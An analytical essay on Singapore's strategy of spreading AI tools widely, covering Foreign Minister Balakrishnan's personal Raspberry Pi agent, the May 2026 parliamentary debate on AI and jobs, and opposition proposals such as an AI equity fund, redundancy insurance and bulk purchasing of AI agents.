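Balakrishnan expects others to build the most advanced AI. In August 2025 he named Silicon Valley, Beijing, Shenzhen and parts of Europe, and said that for the economy and society "it is the rate of AI diffusion that counts". He therefore wants Singapore to adopt AI tools early in every industry. In March 2026 he said much the same about both Singapore and South Korea at a summit between the two countries (Balakrishnan, 2026, *Remarks by Minister for Foreign Affairs Dr Vivian Balakrishnan*). This was slightly awkward because South Korea's president, who was in the audience, wants his country to be one of the world's top three AI powers.

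Singapore's government is still investing more than S$1 billion in AI research and talent between 2025 and 2030, and the prime minister chairs a National AI Council. But a few hundred million dollars a year is far too little to compete with the leading AI companies, so the choice mostly reflects what Singapore can afford.

The strategy has some historical support. Jeffrey Ding argues in *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024) that countries gained most from past industrial revolutions by spreading general-purpose technologies through the whole economy, and that being first to invent them mattered less. There is also early evidence from Singapore, in an August 2026 trade ministry study cited by a commentary on Singapore Law Watch. Firms that adopted AI early tended to have higher revenue and more employees, but the gains were uneven, and the link may only reflect that well-run firms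 adopt AI sooner.

The strategy is harder to reconcile with Balakrishnan's speech of January 2019. He said the world was moving towards winner-takes-all, in which runners-up in the technological contest would fall "exponentially further behind". If that were true of AI, a country of skilled users would still be a runner-up. Diffusion is a good strategy only if suppliers keep competing and selling to Singapore at a reasonable price.

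He has applied the idea to the civil service. Staff don't have to declare when they have used AI, and he expects them to use it as they would a spell check. But he holds each of them "personally, absolutely liable for any mistakes made", so they have to know AI's limits, write good prompts and check the answers.

Making somebody answerable for the work is a good rule for experienced diplomats, who can spot a wrong date or a tactless sentence in a brief. It is harder on new recruits, who may not know enough to catch these errors and still need somebody to teach them how to judge the work.

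### The agent on the Raspberry Pi

In May 2026 Balakrishnan cited his own experience as evidence that anyone can do this. He told a conference of AI engineers that he had been running a personal agent for three months on a Raspberry Pi, a cheap computer about the size of a bank card. His was two or three years old and had eight gigabytes of memory.

The agent is built on NanoClaw, a free program whose code is short enough for him to read. It runs inside a container, which walls it off from the rest of the machine. He liked this because, as a surgeon, he assumes things will go wrong and wants them to "break within barriers". He sends it typed or spoken messages through WhatsApp. A second program stores his speeches, transcripts and other material as a network of people, events, causes and dates. A small model on the Pi searches this network by meaning as well as by keyword. The system also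 turns the material into wiki pages he can read on his other devices. It uses a large language model for heavier work, such as analysis and drafting.

Balakrishnan was visiting 12 countries that month and had to meet hundreds of people, and he wanted to use the agent to look up any fact about a country or person wherever he was. The agent also drafts briefs, speeches and answers to parliamentary questions. He found it so useful that he had "not dared to switch it off". When a new version of NanoClaw came out, he put it on a second computer and left the old one running.

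He concluded from this that the barriers have fallen. He had only assembled tools, without writing any of the main components, and would not even call this "vibe-coding", which means getting an AI to write a program from a description. He reasoned that if a retired eye surgeon can do that on an old hobby computer, teachers, lawyers and technicians can improve their own work too, and that public policy should aim for the "democratisation of these tools".

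He said that the big AI companies are in effect subsidising users by charging less than the service costs, that computing power is scarce, and that electricity has become more expensive. He advised against using a language model where ordinary rule-based software can do the job. He also expected commercial competition, national security and superpower rivalry to affect who gets AI and how fast.

These caveats weaken his larger argument more than he acknowledged. A veteran who trained as an engineer on the G.I. Bill kept that skill for life, but someone whose productivity depends on a language model also depends on one of the companies at the top of the new Gilded Age. That company can raise the price or withdraw the service, so AI tools will spread the benefits only as long as they stay cheap and available.

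### A minister is not an ordinary worker

Balakrishnan is an unusual user. He once translated a Sudoku solver written by Lee Hsien Loong, then prime minister, into another programming language, and he admitted in the May speech that "it does help if you understand coding". He also controls his own working methods. For security, he gives the agent only material that is already public or that he could accept losing. A nurse with patient records or a bank clerk with customer accounts can't do the same.

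Free AI tools are not enough for the many workers whose jobs give them no reason to use them. Irene Ng and colleagues at the National University of Singapore (NUS) studied how young Singaporeans use generative AI. Those with less education had little exposure to it, little access and little use for it in jobs such as retail, delivery and hospitality, while better-educated workers improved through regular practice, according to NUS's *The Singaporean workers who feel AI has nothing to do with them* (2026). The researchers worried less about immediate job losses than about promotion, because a shop assistant who has never used AI may later need it to become a supervisor.

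Trevor Yu (2026), who teaches at NTU's business school, argued in August in *Workers shouldn't have to figure out AI on their own* that national strategy brings real change for employees only when somebody redesigns their work, job by job. He had made the case at greater length in May, in NTU's *AI will change only part of your job*, where he agreed with Balakrishnan that individuals can adapt quickly. For example, a finance analyst can ask AI to explain an odd figure, or a manager can rehearse a difficult conversation with it, without waiting for permission. Yu called the result "shadow productivity" because the time saved never changes how the firm organises or rewards work.

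Yu thinks employers are the ones lagging behind, because they hold strategy sessions about AI but keep the same job descriptions, targets and workflows. If AI produces a first draft in ten minutes but approval still takes a week, the firm has gained very little. Somebody has to decide who checks the draft, who answers for mistakes, and what the writer should do with the time saved. This fits what Chia and colleagues found before generative AI arrived. Workers whose jobs required them to make decisions and find new ways of applying their skills trained more and often earned more, and this was not confined to the highly educated.

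The history of electricity also supports Yu. In *The Dynamo and the Computer* (1990), the economic historian Paul David showed that American factories gained little from electricity while they only replaced a steam engine with one large electric motor. The big gains came in the 1920s, about forty years after the first power stations, once owners had given machines their own motors and rearranged the factory floor around the flow of work. A machinist could not have made those changes alone, however well he understood electricity.

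Balakrishnan's views are closer to Yu's than his Raspberry Pi suggests. In the May speech he also talked about creating value "workflow by workflow" and re-engineering how people work. But he described this mainly as something individuals do for themselves, and a minister can rearrange his own work in ways most employees can't. His best example of redesign comes from his own ministry. A Singaporean who lost a passport abroad once had to visit an embassy, file a police report and wait for a special paper document. Live video and digital identity checks can now make this much simpler, but only because officials changed the procedure and began persuading other governments to accept a digital certificate.

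## Where others in Singapore differ on jobs and the sharing of gains

Singapore's Parliament debated AI and jobs on 6 May 2026, a few weeks after Balakrishnan warned on CNBC about jobless growth. Ng Chee Meng had moved the motion the day before. He leads the National Trades Union Congress (NTUC), the country's union federation, and is an MP for the governing People's Action Party. In *Motion on ‘An Artificial Intelligence with No Jobless Growth’*, Ng (2026) said he was speaking for union leaders and workers who had been discussing AI for about two years.

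The motion asked MPs to recognise AI as a source of growth, insist on fairness, and help workers and firms adapt. It ended by affirming that "Singapore must not have jobless growth, because every worker matters". It was easy to support because it committed the government to no particular law or spending. *Parliament supports motion on ‘no jobless growth’ amid AI disruption* (Koh and Goh, 2026) reported that 24 members spoke over seven hours and that the House backed the motion unanimously.

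Balakrishnan did not speak in the debate. Parliament of Singapore's *Votes and Proceedings* (2026) lists him as absent from it, and the Parliament of Singapore record for 5 May also lists him as absent. Tan See Leng, then manpower minister, and Jasmin Lau, a junior minister for digital development and education, answered the opposition's proposals. As a member of the same government, Balakrishnan presumably accepts its policy, but Tan and Lau made the arguments.

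### The Workers' Party speeches

The Workers' Party, the main opposition party, supported the motion and used the debate to ask who would get the money from AI. He Ting Ru (2026), in *Speech by He Ting Ru On An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition*, cited an IMF estimate that AI could strongly affect the work of about 77% of Singapore's workforce, compared with around 60% across advanced economies. The 77% includes people whom AI makes more productive, so it is not a forecast of job losses. She worried most about clerical and routine office jobs, where AI can do most of the core tasks.

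She accepted that AI would also create well-paid jobs, and that each might support about four more in shops, restaurants and other local services, as studies of places like San Francisco suggest. But she doubted that these local jobs would be good ones or that vulnerable workers would get them. She asked the government to model who gains and who loses in Singapore and to publish the results. The government judges its AI Apprenticeship Programme largely by how many people it trains and how many become AI engineers. She wanted to know what the trainees had done before and what they earned two or three years later.

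In *Speech by Kenneth Tiong On An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition*, Tiong (2026) proposed that Singapore give every citizen access to AI agents and deal with the leading AI companies as seriously as it deals with countries. He also wanted employers to give 90 days' notice before eliminating a role because of AI, and to try retraining or reassigning the worker first.

Tiong took the idea behind this from a court case in Hangzhou. A technology company decided that an AI model could do the job of Zhou, a quality assurance supervisor. It offered him another post at about 40% less pay and dismissed him when he refused. The court ruled for Zhou because the company had chosen to adopt AI and could not treat that choice as an unforeseeable event. Tiong said that in Singapore, retrenchment guidelines are only advisory and the public pays for the worker's retraining.

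### Giam's National AI Equity Fund

Gerald Giam, also of the Workers' Party, wanted to pay citizens a share of the gains directly. Giam (2026), in *National AI Equity Fund*, proposed raising corporate income tax by two percentage points for companies with annual profits above S$100 million, which he expected to bring in S$1.5 billion a year. The government may put up to half of the investment returns on the national reserves into its budget, and Giam would raise this limit to 52.5% to provide another S$1.45 billion.

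Every adult citizen would get S$500 a year, at a total cost of about S$1.5 billion, and the payment would rise as the fund grew. Another S$1.42 billion would pay for training at work through what he called a Mastery Fund. It would cover half of citizens' salaries for six months, up to a cap, when they move into jobs that use AI, and compensate employers for the time senior staff spend mentoring.

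Giam argued that large companies can increasingly grow without hiring, and that Singapore's sovereign investors, GIC and Temasek, profit from automation around the world through stakes in firms such as Anthropic. He thought citizens should receive part of both the companies' and the investors' gains as a dividend. He admitted that the evidence on jobs was mixed, but thought it safer to prepare for the worse outcome. He wanted the dividend to be an entitlement, unlike the vouchers the government gives households at its discretion.

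The fund has less to do with AI than its name suggests. A property developer with S$200 million in profit would pay the extra tax even if it never used AI, while an AI company with ten employees and S$50 million in profit would not. The dividend of S$500 a year is a third of what an unemployed worker can get from SkillsFuture Jobseeker Support in the first month. Giam said the dividend was not meant to replace income. At that size, it would mainly establish a right that later governments could expand.

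### How the government replied

In *Response Speech at Motion “An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition”*, Tan rejected both Giam's fund and a proposal for redundancy insurance from Andre Low, another Workers' Party member. He called them "a settlement" that accepted mass displacement as inevitable, and said they treated Singaporeans as passive passengers. He would rather spend any surplus from AI on training that makes people more valuable to employers. The government had already spent more than S$10 billion on local workforce programmes in five years.

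Mothership (2026) reported that both men rejected the criticism. Giam had reason to, because almost half of his fund was for training, and Tan left this out when he described it. Tan made a stronger point when he said that redistribution is not enough if people are shut out of work.

In *Speech by MOS Jasmin Lau for Parliamentary Motion*, Lau (2026) said workers would not share in the gains from AI automatically. She expected companies to train their existing staff, redesign jobs with them and look for other roles before retrenching anyone. Companies that take public money for this kind of change will have to show results for workers. She ruled out legislating for good outcomes but insisted that "'voluntary' cannot mean 'optional in practice'". It is unclear what would make a company comply if it doesn't want a grant. Still, she wants to influence how companies use AI in the first place,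 which is closer to Acemoglu and Johnson's position than to Balakrishnan's emphasis on skills and tools.

Balakrishnan and the critics agree on much. He expects a new Gilded Age in which the owners of capital and ideas do best. He Ting Ru thinks the benefits will go to a small group unless the government acts, and Giam fears that the owners of capital will leave ordinary employees behind. Tan also accepted that the gains could go to some people and not others. None of them wants to keep AI out of Singapore. The critics also value work as much as the government does, and Tiong ended his speech by saying that a basic income cannot replace being needed.

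### Training or a share of the profits

Balakrishnan mostly agrees with Tan on whether training is enough, although he also supports compensation for those who lose out. He has not said whether citizens should receive a share of AI's profits, or what the government should do if people retrain and still can't find work.

Tan cited a ministry survey in which about three in ten firms had adopted AI. Only about 6% of those had reduced their headcount, while seven in ten reported higher productivity. This is good news for now, but the survey counted firms, not jobs, so a company that hired fewer graduates while expanding elsewhere would not be counted as having cut staff. By August, Liang reported, Tan himself was warning that growth might not create as many jobs as before.

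Low (2026), in *Speech by Andre Low On An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition*, used the ministry's figures on what happens after retrenchment. In the last quarter of 2025, 43.6% of retrenched professionals, managers, executives and technicians had not found work within six months. About four in ten of the retrenched workers who found jobs took lower pay. These people lost their jobs for many reasons, so the figures are better evidence about the safety net than about AI.

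Low's insurance would pay 40% of a worker's last salary for up to six months, funded by small contributions from workers and employers. It would cover high earners, whom Jobseeker Support excludes, although the party's manifesto caps the payment at 40% of the median income. Ng wanted to keep Jobseeker Support but raise its income limit from S$5,000 a month towards the median for professionals, managers and executives. That median was about S$8,400 in 2025, according to *Closing Speech on Motion on ‘An Artificial Intelligence (AI) Transition’* (Ng, 2026). Tan promised to study Ng's proposal.

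Some evidence from Alaska counts against the idea that a dividend makes people passive. The state pays its residents a yearly dividend from its oil wealth, usually larger than Giam's S$500. In *The Labor Market Impacts of Universal and Permanent Cash Transfers* (2022), Damon Jones and Ioana Marinescu compared Alaska with similar states and found no fall in overall employment, though more people worked part time. Giam's dividend would probably not stop many people from working, but it would not help them find jobs either.

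Low also proposed the most useful test of who is right: an annual audit of four sectors in which the government backs AI (advanced manufacturing, connectivity, finance and healthcare). If AI is helping workers instead of replacing them, he argued, wages should rise with productivity. But wages alone could mislead. If a bank halved its staff, produced as much as before and doubled the pay of everyone who remained, wages would have kept up with productivity even though half the staff had lost their jobs.

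The audit would therefore also have to count jobs. If jobs and total pay held up for several years in the sectors that use AI most, Tan and Balakrishnan would be right to rely on training. If jobs and total pay fell there while profits rose, even though workers had retrained, the case for giving citizens a share of those profits would be much stronger.

### Cheap tools and foreign owners

Balakrishnan gave his speech on democratising AI tools ten days after the debate. He acknowledged that today's prices are in effect subsidised, but he did not discuss who should keep the profits, or what Singapore should do if a supplier raised its prices sharply or cut the country off.

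These are Tiong's main worries. He noted that Anthropic blocks access to its models from mainland China, Hong Kong and Macau, and asked whether Singapore would be "price-takers forever". Balakrishnan used the same term in 2017 to argue for adopting technology early, while Tiong uses it to argue for bargaining. He wants the government to buy access to AI agents in bulk, much as it negotiates energy supplies. In return, Singapore could use its experience with construction and water reuse to help AI companies build data centres around Southeast Asia. That might get Singapore a discount, but with about six million people it is a small customer, and the companies can find other partners.

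Tan replied that not everyone needs the most advanced agents and that free versions are good enough for many people. The government is offering six months of premium tools to people who take selected AI courses, which he said directs the money to those who are serious about learning. But Saktiandi Supaat, an MP from the governing party who co-proposed the motion, also said that no Singaporean should be priced out.

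Historical evidence partly supports Balakrishnan. In *Schumpeterian Profits in the American Economy* (2004), the economist William Nordhaus estimated that innovators kept about 2% of the value that new technology created in the postwar United States. Most of the rest went to consumers, largely through lower prices. For AI, Stanford's *AI Index Report 2025* found that the price of using a model as good as the one behind the original ChatGPT fell by a factor of about 280 in two years. But agents use far more computing power than chatbots, and Nordhaus's average covers many industries with more competitors than advanced AI has.

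Cheap tools can also spread benefits without raising wages. If only a few accountants have a good AI agent, they can do more work and earn more. Once every accountant has one, competition pushes down fees, and most of the gain goes to their clients. Universal access would still stop poorer workers from falling behind richer ones, which is a good reason to provide it, but it wouldn't necessarily give workers as a whole a larger share of the economy.

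The government could settle its argument with Tiong by giving away some premium subscriptions by lottery, without requiring a course, and comparing the winners' later earnings with the losers'. If the winners did no better, Tan would be right to attach conditions. Foreign ownership of the models will matter less if several companies keep competing and the price of a given piece of work keeps falling. But if prices rise once firms rely on agents, much of the gain will leave the country.

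### How fast to adopt AI

On 8 October 2026 Prime Minister Lawrence Wong told a Forbes conference that Singapore wanted to share the benefits of AI widely and protect every worker, though not every job, according to *S’pore to ensure gains from AI rollout are shared widely* (Devaraj, 2026). Four days later Tan Su Shan, chief executive of the bank DBS, asked him whether this meant going a bit slower on AI to avoid leaving anyone behind.

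Wong replied that Singapore had chosen the harder option. If AI spread over a decade or so, he said, affected workers would have time to retrain and find new jobs. If it spread so fast that it caused massive unemployment around the world, he expected a very strong backlash (Devaraj, *S’pore seeks to be a better society enabled by AI*, 2026). He accepted that companies would still lay people off: "And we are not saying zero retrenchments" (AsiaOne, *Reskilling and upskilling workers amid AI adoption the harder but more sustainable*, 2026). He wanted companies to give workers advance notice so that unions could help them.

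He said in the same conversation that he wanted employers to "harness AI fully", and he did not announce a limit on how fast they could adopt it. The government can control the pace in some industries. Self-driving cars need its approval, for example, and it plans to introduce them gradually, partly to protect drivers' livelihoods. But an accounting firm can subscribe to an AI agent at any time without approval. In such cases the government has to rely on persuasion and grants. The unions administer the grants, and firms that receive them are expected to retrain their workers.

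Balakrishnan's past statements favour fast adoption of AI. He has said that the rate of diffusion is what counts, and his argument that a small country can't shelter from change is also a problem for Wong's ten-year timeline. A Singaporean firm that takes ten years to adopt AI may lose its customers to a foreign one that takes three. But Balakrishnan feared in 2019 that new jobs would arrive too slowly, and he expects the same kind of backlash as Wong does. He has not said whether he would accept slower adoption to protect beginners, so it is hard to tell how far the two men disagree.

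Fast adoption of AI could do lasting damage at the entry level, because beginners learn by doing the routine work that AI takes over. Jamus Lim of the Workers' Party called this a "chicken-and-egg problem" in the May debate, since graduates can't gain experience if nobody hires them. Companies also risk losing the beginners they train to competitors, so each would rather let another do the training. The Straits Times commentary *Can Singapore's protect every worker doctrine take on AI* (2026) argued that a smaller team with AI can make sense for one firm while the country runs short of experienced people ten years later. It suggested a temporary hiring credit for firms that take on graduates.

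In March, the government had already decided against a general subsidy of this kind. The Ministry of Manpower said that most graduates found jobs within months without one, and that companies might replace older workers with cheaper graduates. Ng also warned that employers might stop paying full wages if the subsidy came too early. Evidence from Sweden is more encouraging. In *Payroll Taxes, Firm Behavior, and Rent Sharing* (2019), Emmanuel Saez, Benjamin Schoefer and David Seim found that a large cut in payroll tax for young workers raised their employment by two to three percentage points. Firms with many young workers also grew and raised pay for older staff. But Sweden had high youth unemployment at the time, so the same policy would probably waste more money in Singapore today.

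The government could find out whether rapid AI adoption conflicts with training beginners by tracking graduates at firms that adopt AI at different rates. If the fastest adopters still hire beginners and promote them at the usual rate, Singapore can have both the rapid diffusion Balakrishnan wants and the career ladder Wong wants. If they hire fewer beginners even when they have good training programmes, the government will need to pay for entry-level jobs or slow adoption where it can. It would have to act on the hiring figures rather than wait for a shortage of experienced staff, which might not show up until the 2030s.
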